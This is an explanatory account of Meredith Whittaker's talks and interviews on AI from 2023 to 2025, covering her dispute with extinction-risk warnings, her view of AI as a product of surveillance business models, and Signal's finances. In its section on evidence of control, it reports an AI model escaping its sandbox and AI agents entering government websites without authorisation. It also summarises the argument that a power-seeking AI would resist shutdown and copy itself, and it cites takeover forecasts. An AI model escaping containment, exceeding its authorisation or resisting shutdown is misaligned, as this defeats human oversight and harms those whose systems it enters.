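# Meredith Whittaker's interviews and talks on AI, 2023 to 2025

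## Whittaker's career, Signal, and the record of appearances

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the American nonprofit that runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a prominent critic of the AI industry. She worked at Google for 13 years, helped organise two large staff protests there, co-founded a research institute on the social effects of AI, and advised the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). She moved to Signal in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

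In the interviews and talks that followed, her emphasis shifted. In the middle of 2023 she was mostly answering warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. From that autumn through 2024 her main argument was that today's AI grew out of the business of collecting personal data. By 2025 her subject was the danger to private messages from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user by operating other software. She has kept to that subject since. Constantin (2026) reported in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that she described agents such as Microsoft's Copilot as a backdoor to private data.

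### Google, 2006 to 2019

Whittaker had a degree in rhetoric and English literature from Berkeley when she joined Google in July 2006 in a temporary technical support job. She later founded the company's Open Research Group and co-founded M-Lab, which, according to the FTC, is the world's largest source of open data on internet performance.

Whittaker says her doubts about AI began in about 2013, when Google was shifting to machine learning and retraining its engineers. She controlled a budget, and someone pitched her a machine-learning system that would predict future genocides. In a TIME profile published in September 2023, she recalled asking, "How do you define genocide?" She also wanted to know how the builders would teach the system what a genocide looks like, and what would happen "when your system tips the scales".

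The questions concern how such systems work. A predictor of this kind learns from past cases that people have labelled, so someone has to decide which massacres count, and governments and historians disagree about that. There are also few cases to learn from, and a government that acts on a forecast may change the outcome. Still, the story rests on Whittaker's memory of a conversation from about ten years earlier, and the profile does not include the proposer's name or what happened to the idea. The story is therefore better evidence of how she came to her view than of what Google was building.

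At roughly the same time, Edward Snowden disclosed that the US government was gathering internet data in bulk. Whittaker began learning how AI worked, and concluded that it needed amounts of data and computing power that only the richest technology companies had. Her later argument about concentration of power grew out of this conclusion. She argues that a few companies control the data, computing power and distribution that modern AI needs.

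Open conflict came in 2018 over Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video imagery, which could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked for a policy of never building warfare technology. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures while the letter was still circulating. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, put the final number at about 4,000 and reported a dozen resignations. Google decided not to renew the contract.

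Whittaker helped lead that protest and was a central organiser of the next, in November 2018, when some 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment and its broader policies on equity and transparency. In April 2019 Google dissolved a newly formed AI ethics council after staff, including Whittaker, objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

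Whittaker and Google disagree about what happened next. For *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*, Kowitt (2019) obtained an internal letter by Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout. Whittaker wrote that once the council was gone, Google told her that her role would change dramatically, and that to stay she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both inside the company and at the outside institute she had co-founded. Stapleton described a demotion that management reversed only after she hired a lawyer. A Google spokesperson said that the company regularly gives staff new assignments and that "There has been no retaliation here." The letter is the account of two people with a grievance, and Google's statement does not address Whittaker's claim about the outside institute.

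Whittaker left Google in July 2019, which the company confirmed to the press, according to Hamilton's *Another leader of the giant Google Walkout protest is leaving the company*. TIME reports that she quit, while Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* reports that Google pushed her out. The organisers' Medium account, GoogleWalkout, published her farewell note to colleagues as *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*. In the note, written three years before she began running Signal, she writes warmly about her teachers and friends at the company. She also warns, in a line the news site Context later quoted, that the "use of AI for social control and oppression is already emerging".

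### From AI Now to Signal

The outside institute was the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social consequences of AI. Whittaker and the researcher Kate Crawford started it in 2017, and after leaving Google, Whittaker was its faculty director and a research professor at the university. In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, the agency that enforces US competition and consumer protection law, appointed her senior adviser on AI. Two AI Now colleagues, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, joined the agency with her. According to TIME, her job was to advise on the link between concentrated corporate power and the harms of AI.

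Whittaker had sat on Signal's board since 2020 when she took the new post of president. She announced the appointment in *A Message from Signal's New President*, posted under the staff username meredith-signal (2022), and listed strategy, financial sustainability and "sharpening and broadening Signal's public communications" among her duties.

### How Signal works and who pays for it

Signal carries text messages, files and calls with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. To do this, two phones establish a shared secret through a server without revealing it to the server. In the textbook version, one phone picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, and the other picks b and publishes gᵇ. The arithmetic used makes working back from gᵃ to a too hard for any existing computer. Each phone then raises the other's public number to the power of its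 own secret number, and both get the same result because (gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ. The server has seen only gᵃ and gᵇ and cannot compute that result from them. From this shared secret, the phones derive the keys that encrypt and decrypt each message.

Signal's servers hold encrypted messages in a queue until delivery and then delete them. *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive* (Whittaker and Lund, 2023) points out that this lets Signal rent servers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft without those companies being able to read any messages. Signal also tries not to learn who is writing to whom, which takes more work than hiding the text. Letting users find their friends without revealing their address books to Signal once took nearly 600 servers, at more than $2 million a year. Better algorithms and hardware later cut the number of servers to about ten.

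Signal's protections cover a message in transit, but not on the device. The phone's operating system can access what Signal displays, and a program can scan a message before Signal encrypts it, without having to break the encryption. Two of Whittaker's later campaigns concerned this gap. In 2023 she campaigned against a British bill that would let an agency mandate such scanning, and in 2025 she campaigned against AI agents.

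Signal's money comes mainly from donations, on top of a large initial loan from Brian Acton, who co-founded the foundation. Whittaker and Lund put the cost of infrastructure as of November 2023 at about $14 million a year. The biggest item, $6 million, was for the text messages and calls that verify new users' phone numbers. About 50 employees cost another $19 million. They expected Signal to need about $50 million a year by 2025. In 2024 the foundation took in roughly $29.4 million and spent $38 million. In September 2025 Signal introduced its first paid feature, a backup plan for photos and other media at $1.99 a month. jimio (2025) explained in *Introducing Signal Secure Backups* that Signal charges for the plan because storage is expensive and Signal will not sell data to pay for it.

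Most of Signal's rivals make money by collecting data about people's behaviour and selling it, or using it to target advertising or sell predictions. Fortune (2022) introduced Whittaker to its readers through her name for this, the "surveillance business model". A company gives a service away, records what people do on it, and charges advertisers to reach the people most likely to respond. People join the service their friends already use, so the biggest collectors of data get bigger. In the meredith-signal post, Whittaker blamed these network effects for the monopoly position of a handful of companies, and she was already calling AI built on such data "surveillance derivatives".

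She traces the model to the mid-1990s. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A Conversation with Meredith Whittaker, President of Signal*, she said the Clinton administration had opened networked computing to private business and left the industry to regulate itself on privacy.

Whittaker and Lund add that strong encryption has spread slowly in the industry partly because companies cannot make money from data they cannot read. WhatsApp does not fit this explanation well, because it encrypts the contents of messages with Signal's own protocol even though its owner, Meta, depends on advertising. Whittaker and Lund partly answer this by noting that many large companies can still see who talks to whom and match that against social media activity. The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading regulators about the possibility of such matching when it bought WhatsApp.

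### The speaker's interest

Whittaker has studied the AI industry as an academic and a government adviser, and she also runs a product that competes with Meta's. People she persuades that large technology companies handle private data badly are more likely to use Signal and donate to it. She told her interviewer Hendrix, who disclosed giving Signal about $5 a month, that small donations were one of her "key focuses". In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a talk at a security research conference in San Diego, Whittaker (2024) introduced herself as Signal's president and "a longtime scholar and tech worker". She had already taken a side in the research she presented, a year's work on "how we can win in the fight for privacy".

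Whittaker's job at Signal gives more reason to discount some of her claims than others. "No one wants AI in their messaging app," she told Nolan (2025), in *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat*. She was criticizing WhatsApp, a competitor, and Nolan notes that some users do want translation and summaries. Her claims about what an operating system can read on a phone are technical, and outsiders can check them. Signal also has no investors to enrich, and the core of her case predates the job. Since July 2025 she has also sat on the board of the German publisher Hubert Burda Media.

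### The appearances

Some records of Whittaker's appearances are more complete than others. Signal published the full text of the San Diego keynote. The session at the SXSW festival in Austin was posted online as video, according to SXSW's *A Conversation About Online Security and Confidentiality with Signal President Meredith Whittaker* (2025). Hendrix published a lightly edited transcript, and The Wire released its interview from RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology, as both a video and an article. In the Fast Company, Context, TIME and Nolan articles, the reporter chose which of her words to quote.

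Other remarks come from press reports or short notices. re:publica's programme note, *#rp23 keynote speaker Meredith Whittaker* (2023), confirms her keynote at the Berlin festival, but the quotations come from Meyer's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023). Meyer called her "entirely dismissive" of AI's benefits, based on one answer after the speech. IAPP's *Signal president dives into privacy in an AI world* (2024) relays only one sentence of her Wall Street Journal interview at Davos.

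HOLO's *Venn Diagram of AI Concerns and Privacy Concerns a Circle* (2023) quotes a few lines from a Bloomberg panel, and HOLO also quoted her prize speech in Hamburg the next year. UTS's *Technology, ethics and responsible AI development* and AlgorithmWatch's *The Individual in the Machine* (2025) are the hosts' write-ups of their own events. Readers can use the San Diego text, but not an isolated sentence from Davos, to settle an argument about exactly what she meant.

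The table lists the main appearances. Whittaker also spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and at a summit held by the news company Axios.

| Date | Venue | Format | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fast Company | Interview | Reply to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton |
| Early June 2023 | Context | Interview | Privacy law and labour organising |
| 5 June 2023 | re:publica, Berlin | Keynote | AI and the surveillance business model |
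| June 2023 | RightsCon, San José, Costa Rica | Panel; interview with The Wire on 7 June | Threats to encryption; AI |
| 18 June 2023 | Tech Policy Press | Podcast with Hendrix | Encryption laws and child safety |
| June 2023 | Bloomberg Technology Summit | Panel | People as "subjects" of AI |
| September 2023 | TIME | Interview for a profile | Origins of her doubts about AI |
| September 2023 | TechCrunch Disrupt, San Francisco | On-stage interview | AI and surveillance |
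| January 2024 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Press interview | Privacy and safety |
| 27 February 2024 | NDSS security symposium, San Diego | Keynote | AI, encryption and the policies of the 1990s |
| May 2024 | VivaTech, Paris | Conference appearance | AI and mass surveillance |
| 2024 | Helmut Schmidt Future Prize, Hamburg | Acceptance speech | Generative AI as a product of surveillance |
| 2024 | Democracy Forum, University of Technology Sydney | Keynote | Big Tech's business model |
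| 7 March 2025 | SXSW, Austin | Keynote conversation with the podcaster Guy Kawasaki | Online security and confidentiality |
| 25 September 2025 | AlgorithmWatch and Publix | Public talk | Privacy and operating-system providers |
| November 2025 | Slush, Helsinki | Interview with Nolan | AI agents and secure messaging |

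## May to June 2023: the reply to warnings of human extinction

In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, resigned from Google and warned that AI could soon become more intelligent than humans and learn how to destroy them. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, released a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it.

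Journalists asked Whittaker for her reaction, and she gave much the same response in several interviews and a keynote in Berlin over May and June. She said that nobody had evidence of a coming superintelligence, that AI already threatened some people's existence, that talk of extinction distracted from corporate control, and that the warnings served the companies issuing them.

The quarrel began before Hinton resigned. Researchers who study bias and exploitation usually call their field AI ethics, and those who worry about losing control of AI call theirs AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson telling an audience in November 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

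### The dispute with Hinton

Whittaker first criticised Hinton's conduct. In the week he resigned, she told Fast Company that she was watching an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not helped when younger colleagues took risks. She named Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google. According to the magazine, Google fired Gebru in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised groups. Whittaker also said she had never seen Hinton at a rally when she was protesting at Google.

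Hinton had said on CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving. "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," Whittaker replied, but she thought speaking out after leaving was less effective, because employees who stay can collectively refuse to work. She added that the people who raised concrete concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that their warnings had been easier to ignore than those of "the father".

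Hinton did not answer the magazine's request for comment. His absence from a rally supports Whittaker's complaint about whom the press and the industry had chosen to listen to, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### Evidence of superintelligence

When Fast Company asked whether people should worry about AI coming to life and wiping out humanity, Whittaker said there was no evidence that large machine-learning models "have the spark of consciousness". She said chatbots that seem to listen put people into "a kind of trance", much as children telling ghost stories frighten one another. She added that people can still unplug the servers.

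The case for existential risk does not depend on consciousness. In a scholarly review of such scenarios, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe the worry as a power-seeking system seizing control of critical infrastructure or of humanity. The usual argument starts with a system that plans better than people do and whose goal differs somewhat from the one its makers intended. Such a system has reason to gather money, computers and access, because these would help it reach almost any goal, and to avoid being switched off, because that would prevent it from reaching its goal. It would not need feelings to do this, just as a chess program does not need them to defend its king.

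Whittaker's remark about the servers does address the argument, since she denies that a system could stop people from switching it off. Those who fear a loss of control would reply that a system that plans well enough would expect people to try, and might copy itself elsewhere first.

Her Berlin speech of 5 June 2023, which re:publica (2023) listed as the opening keynote, addressed the argument more directly. Meyer reports that she denied anyone had evidence that a "malevolent superintelligence" was near or would ever arrive. Later that month, Heaven quoted the best-known version of her reply in an MIT Technology Review article, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*: "Ghost stories are contagious—it's really exciting and stimulating to be afraid." She also told Heaven that there was no more evidence for these risks than there had been in 1950.

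Part of her explanation concerned the name "artificial intelligence". In an interview at RightsCon, she told The Wire that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in the mid-1950s to attract military funders and to exclude a rival, Norbert Wiener, who called the field cybernetics. She described "artificial intelligence" as "a marketing term more than a technical term" and said it makes statistics sound magical.

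Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, also dismissed the warnings of extinction in 2023, calling them "preposterously ridiculous". He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom signed the statement. But the comparison with 1950 was too strong even in 2023. No machine could hold a conversation or write a program in 1950, and ChatGPT could do both by 2023. This is evidence for one half of the case for existential risk, that machines can approach human abilities, but not for the other half, that people would lose control of them.

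Evidence on control has since appeared. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, TIME). In September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Neither episode was a bid for power, and OpenAI was still able to stop the training, which fits Whittaker's point about the plug. But the control argument predicts that systems will get out of their confines, so "no evidence" is no longer accurate.

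The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has a far more alarming forecast. He thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post that also covers many sceptics.

### Whose existence

On CNN, Hinton said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker told Fast Company she found this stunning. She said AI's present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, for whom they are existential. She heard Hinton's remark as saying, "Those aren't existential to me."

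She developed the point on Slate's podcast *What Next* during that year's Hollywood writers' strike. Belshaw reproduces the passage in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that if society waits for a danger that also includes "the most privileged person in the entire world", it treats the dangers to everyone else as unimportant until that person is at risk too. She called this "another way of sitting on our hands".

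Much of this disagreement is about the word "existential". Hinton was talking about the existence of the species, and Whittaker about the lives and livelihoods of particular people. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Heaven that the drafters wrote "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean "a lot of things to a lot of different people". Even in Whittaker's sense, the word fits some of her examples only loosely. In the Slate interview she said that AI threatens people's existence or has "otherwise shaped and harmed" it, a phrase broad enough to include much lesser harms.

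Context, which interviewed her just before RightsCon, listed documented harms of AI, including racial bias in facial recognition, abusive working conditions for people in Kenya who label training data, environmental damage from computing, and AI-written propaganda. These harms are serious but mostly not lethal. Her own protest against Project Maven concerned a deadlier use of AI.

Hinton's ranking is based on scale. Extinction would kill the low-wage workers Whittaker was speaking for along with everyone else, and no later generation could repair it. A person can believe that and still want action on biased software today, and Hendrycks said that many of the signatories also worried about other risks. Whittaker's better reply concerns probability, since the harms Context listed have already happened, whereas researchers dispute whether extinction is likely at all. A ranking by severity alone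 leaves out that difference, so the argument depends on how good the evidence for extinction risk is.

### Distraction

Whittaker told Fast Company that "war-game hypotheticals" were drawing attention away from the handful of corporations that decide what AI gets built and whom it serves. She told The Wire that regulators had been dealing with workers' rights, monopoly and surveillance. The extinction statement, she said, moved the problem 20, 40 or 70 years into the future and had regulators "regulate based on a fantasy not reality". She called this a classic tactic of businesses that see regulation coming and try to co-opt it.

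The claim is partly about what ordinary people worry about, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in an experiment, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read accounts of AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

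Whittaker, though, worried mainly about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, accepts the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether the same talk changes what institutions fund and regulate. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that it does, and points to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose remit centred on extreme and hypothetical risks. But the essay concedes that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms as well as adding rules for future systems. Evidence of distraction would have to show that a government dropped or weakened work on present harms as a result, not just that it created a new body with a new remit.

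*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds a similar gap in a common form of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these then draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. The analysis acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

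Whittaker's timescale also looks less plausible now than it did in 2023. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. If they are even roughly right, a regulator who works on the problem now is preparing for something that could happen well before 2060.

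### Self-interest and the pauses of 2026

Extinction warnings could benefit an AI company in two ways. A product that might end the world sounds valuable, and rules written to prevent that can keep smaller competitors out. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted AI built as fast as possible, made the argument about competitors the same week as Whittaker's keynote. Meyer quotes him warning of "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors".

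"I am not saying that all who believe this are disingenuous," Whittaker told The Wire, adding that she was describing the statement's effect. She also said that technology companies were claiming AI is conscious, though the extinction statement does not mention consciousness.

The case for the first benefit has grown stronger since 2023. Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI's dangers, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. The timing is suggestive, but investors had many other reasons to buy. And if warnings of doom were simply good marketing, every AI company should have been issuing them. In 2023 LeCun's employer was spending heavily on AI, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the subject "an absurd use of our time".

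OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, which makes it possible to test whether they meant their warnings, since a company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August, after the sandbox escape. It paused again in September, the second time in three months, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident of having additional safeguards, according to Beaumont. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Withholding a product costs money, but both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and any company worried about legal risk might have done the same without fearing for humanity.

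Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in that way. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

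The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Dario's essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so other countries would probably have to slow down too.

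Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds, using the same group's model of AI progress, that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during the wait, and that model is only slightly behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who thinks the danger is real and close, was nearly speechless at how small the offer was.

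These criticisms concern the benefit to the world, not the cost to Anthropic. Losing six weeks to competitors could be expensive even if it did little to postpone dangerous AI, but investors did not seem to think it would be. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the rise is consistent with looking responsible being good for business.

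The pauses count against the crude version of the claim, that the warnings are a sales pitch nobody at the companies believes. They count much less against Whittaker's own version, which is about who makes the decisions, because both companies chose when to stop, for how long, and when to start again. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this criticism of Amodei. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harms worse, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to banking regulators, because banks obey regulators who can punish them.

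### Labour organising and privacy law

After the Berlin keynote, Meyer asked Whittaker whether she saw any positive uses for today's AI. She said one could float "a billion hypotheticals", but all would need large changes to the incentives of the big technology companies. Meyer complained that this dismissed every benefit. He described her, Andreessen and the people warning of doom as three extremes that left policymakers little middle ground.

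Her answer was about who would profit, and it does not imply that the technology is useless. But Meyer had asked about the AI of 2023, which people were already using to translate text and transcribe speech, so calling its benefits hypothetical did not answer him. The audience had been friendlier. Goethe-Institut's *On the Affordances of Technology*, written by two visitors, reports that she told the audience they probably all used Signal already, and that they agreed.

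In these interviews, Whittaker offered two main ways to change the incentives. One was labour organising. She told The Wire that AI depends on workers at every stage to label the data, correct the systems until they are fit to use, and check their output afterwards. Since AI needs these workers, they can exert pressure by refusing to work. Her example was the striking Hollywood writers, who wanted a say over whether studios used AI at all. Her own experience also supported organising, since Google had dropped Project Maven after its staff protested.

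*Pacing the Frontier* is also collective action by AI workers, but it concerns the risk she doubted. It is milder than what she had in mind, because the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development and do not threaten to stop work.

The other remedy was law, above all privacy law. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had compared regulating AI to fixing a rocket in flight. Whittaker answered that a European ban on surveillance would halt the rocket by cutting off the data and profits that drive it. She said the problem was companies with too much power, not "science run amok", and she also favoured breaking up the largest technology companies or forcing them to separate their businesses.

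A privacy law would most affect systems built from records of people's behaviour. It would have less effect on chatbots, which learn largely from public text. Context mentions Wikipedia, patent databases and the forums of an online game. Breaking up the large companies could even worsen the danger described in the extinction statement. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition stops any one company from slowing down, and a break-up might produce more competitors. This problem did not arise for Whittaker in 2023, because she did not think there was a race toward anything that could end humanity. She worried instead about the data, and by late June, on the Bloomberg panel that HOLO quotes, she was calling AI itself "a surveillance technology".

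## September 2023 to 2024: AI as a product of the surveillance business

By September 2023, Whittaker was arguing that today's AI grew out of the surveillance business model, in which companies earn money from data about people's behaviour, and that AI was now expanding that business. "The Venn diagram of privacy concerns and AI concerns is a circle," she told TIME, reusing an image from her Bloomberg panel in June. She used it again at TechCrunch Disrupt, a start-up conference in San Francisco. Maruccia's *AI is a surveillance technology, says Signal boss* quotes her as adding there that AI "requires the surveillance business model".

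She set out the history behind these claims on 27 February 2024, in her keynote to security researchers in San Diego.

### From the 1990s to AlexNet

The keynote begins with a fight over encryption. For most of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Technology companies wanted the restrictions lifted because few people would shop online without encryption. In 1999 the government agreed to lift most of them, and many engineers remember this as a victory for privacy. Whittaker told her audience that the real result was "to trade privacy for encryption".

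Her reason was a 1997 policy paper from the Clinton administration. *The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet and set no limits on what companies could record about people. That gave companies a reason to learn as much as they could about their users. Encryption did not stop them, because they decided where to use it. Companies quickly encrypted card payments, but the large email providers never made end-to-end encryption a standard feature.

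Whittaker took much of this from Matthew Crain's book *Profit over Privacy*. Crain found that officials had considered other ways to fund the internet, including subscriptions and public money, and that some government advisers had warned about privacy. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Whittaker called the business model "contingent" and said that a moderate reading of the EU's data protection law would already support a ban on surveillance advertising.

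She also suggested that the security services stopped fighting over encryption because they expected to get the companies' data instead. The documents Snowden leaked describe a National Security Agency programme, begun in 2000, that sought such access. But Whittaker told the audience she had "no hard proof" of the motive.

In 2012 three researchers published AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Its basic technique dated from the 1980s, and the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power. Google and Meta had plenty of both because of their advertising businesses. Google soon hired all three researchers, and Meta hired LeCun, whose earlier work AlexNet built on. The companies could use the technique to target advertisements and arrange news feeds, and later to enter new markets. Whittaker argued that AI then gave them another reason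 to collect data, since larger models need more of it.

AlexNet fits this history less well than the hiring does. Hinton and his colleagues built it at the University of Toronto and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. The photographs came from ImageNet, which academics had assembled using image search engines and paid people to label. Advertising helped pay for the search engines, but the researchers didn't need an advertising company's computers or its records of people's behaviour. The companies' wealth explains much better why the technique grew so fast afterwards and who profited.

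Whittaker also played down later inventions. Modern chatbots rely on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. She accepted in a later speech that new designs had appeared, but said that data and computing power still determined who won.

### Data that AI systems create

The second half of the argument is that an AI system's guesses about a person become more data about them. A phone company can work out where someone is from the mast their phone connects to, but an AI system can also guess things that nobody has measured.

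At Disrupt, Whittaker gave the example of a camera that is supposed to read the emotions of passers-by. The software finds a face, compares it with examples it has learned from, and labels the person happy, sad or dishonest. The person never disclosed this and may not know the record exists. Maruccia reports that she called such data "pseudo-scientific" and said that companies sell these systems to employers, governments and border agencies, which can use them to decide who gets a job or enters a country.

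An inaccurate camera can do as much damage as an accurate one if the official who reads the result believes it. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that facial movements do not reliably show what people feel, which is good reason to doubt such results. The EU has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, but the ban does not cover border control.

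This half of the argument does not depend on the history, because a camera that guesses moods would be a surveillance device even if its maker had never sold an advertisement. But this half applies only to systems that draw conclusions about people, and plenty of AI does other things, such as translating manuals. Signal itself uses a small AI model that finds faces in a photograph so that the user can blur them. The feature runs entirely on the phone, and Whittaker described it at Disrupt as a good use of AI.

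Her own examples also show that concerns about AI and concerns about privacy only partly overlap. In San Diego she described Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska who went to prison after Meta gave police unencrypted messages about her daughter's abortion. This was a serious privacy harm that did not require AI. The Hollywood writers she often praised were worried about AI, but mainly about its effect on their pay and jobs.

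### Other audiences

Whittaker adapted the argument to her audience. She stressed to TIME that companies had scraped the work of writers and artists from the internet, often without permission, to build systems that could undercut them. She talked at Disrupt about the poorly paid workers who correct AI systems and could become targets of those systems. Both complaints concern consent and pay more than surveillance.

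Whittaker made the economic point most bluntly in a 2023 interview with CNBC, which Nordot reported, when she called AI "fundamentally a technology that is derivative of centralized corporate power and control".

In January 2024 she made the same argument to executives and politicians at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CNBC Africa's *AI hype is threatening privacy, warns Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024) quotes her as saying that the hype was "stripping people of personal privacy". The Wall Street Journal also interviewed her there before a live audience for a podcast episode, The Journal's *What Happens to Privacy in the Age of AI?* (2024), about whether it is dangerous for a small number of companies to control AI. The surviving quotations from Davos add little to what she had said before.

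In her speech accepting the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize in Hamburg on 15 May 2024, Whittaker compared targeted advertising with targeted killing, according to the text reposted on NewsBlur. An advertising system shows someone an ad for a scooter because people with similar data bought one. In what the US military called a signature strike, a drone attacked people because their behaviour matched a pattern officials associated with terrorism.

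She then discussed Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, according to the magazine +972. Whittaker called it "the AI-driven logic of ad targeting, but for killing". She argued that the kind of mistake that wastes a little money in advertising kills people when it happens in a system like Lavender. The Israeli army disputes +972's account and says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack.

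Lavender shows how dangerous it can be to sort people by their data, but it is weak evidence about the advertising business. By Whittaker's own account, the data came from a government's surveillance of Palestinians. She inferred the link to industry, saying that the system "almost certainly" relied on large American cloud companies. Her inference gained some support in September 2025, when Microsoft cut off certain services to an Israeli intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, though this does not establish that Lavender ran there.

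Eight days after Hamburg, she said at VivaTech, a large start-up fair in Paris, that worries about surveillance and worries about AI were "two framings of the same thing". In The Star's *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss*, she also says that most people are not users of AI but have it used on them by employers, police and governments. Many people now use chatbots themselves and also have AI used on them. Her other new point was that AI companies like to talk about solving the climate crisis but earn their money from "massive contracts" with oil and gas companies looking for more to extract.

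At a summit in New York in June, she predicted that the pressure on privacy would increase. Training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, she said, and companies that were "basically promising God and delivering email prompts" had to earn that money back. Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* reports her view that they would inevitably turn to selling personal information. She also called Recall, a new Microsoft feature that keeps a searchable record of what someone does on their computer, "a dangerous honeypot for hackers". Microsoft responded that users could delete records, exclude apps and pause the feature.

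In New York she also said that AI is "not a useless technology", and that large pattern-recognising models are useful in some places and should not be used in others. A year earlier in Berlin, when Meyer asked her about the benefits of AI, she had offered only hypotheticals. In Sydney she repeated a line she had used in Hamburg, with UTS quoting her as accusing the industry of selling "the derivatives of the toxic surveillance business model" as scientific innovation.

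### Open models

One possible answer to the concentration of power is for developers to publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Many companies call this open-source AI, although they often withhold the training data and methods.

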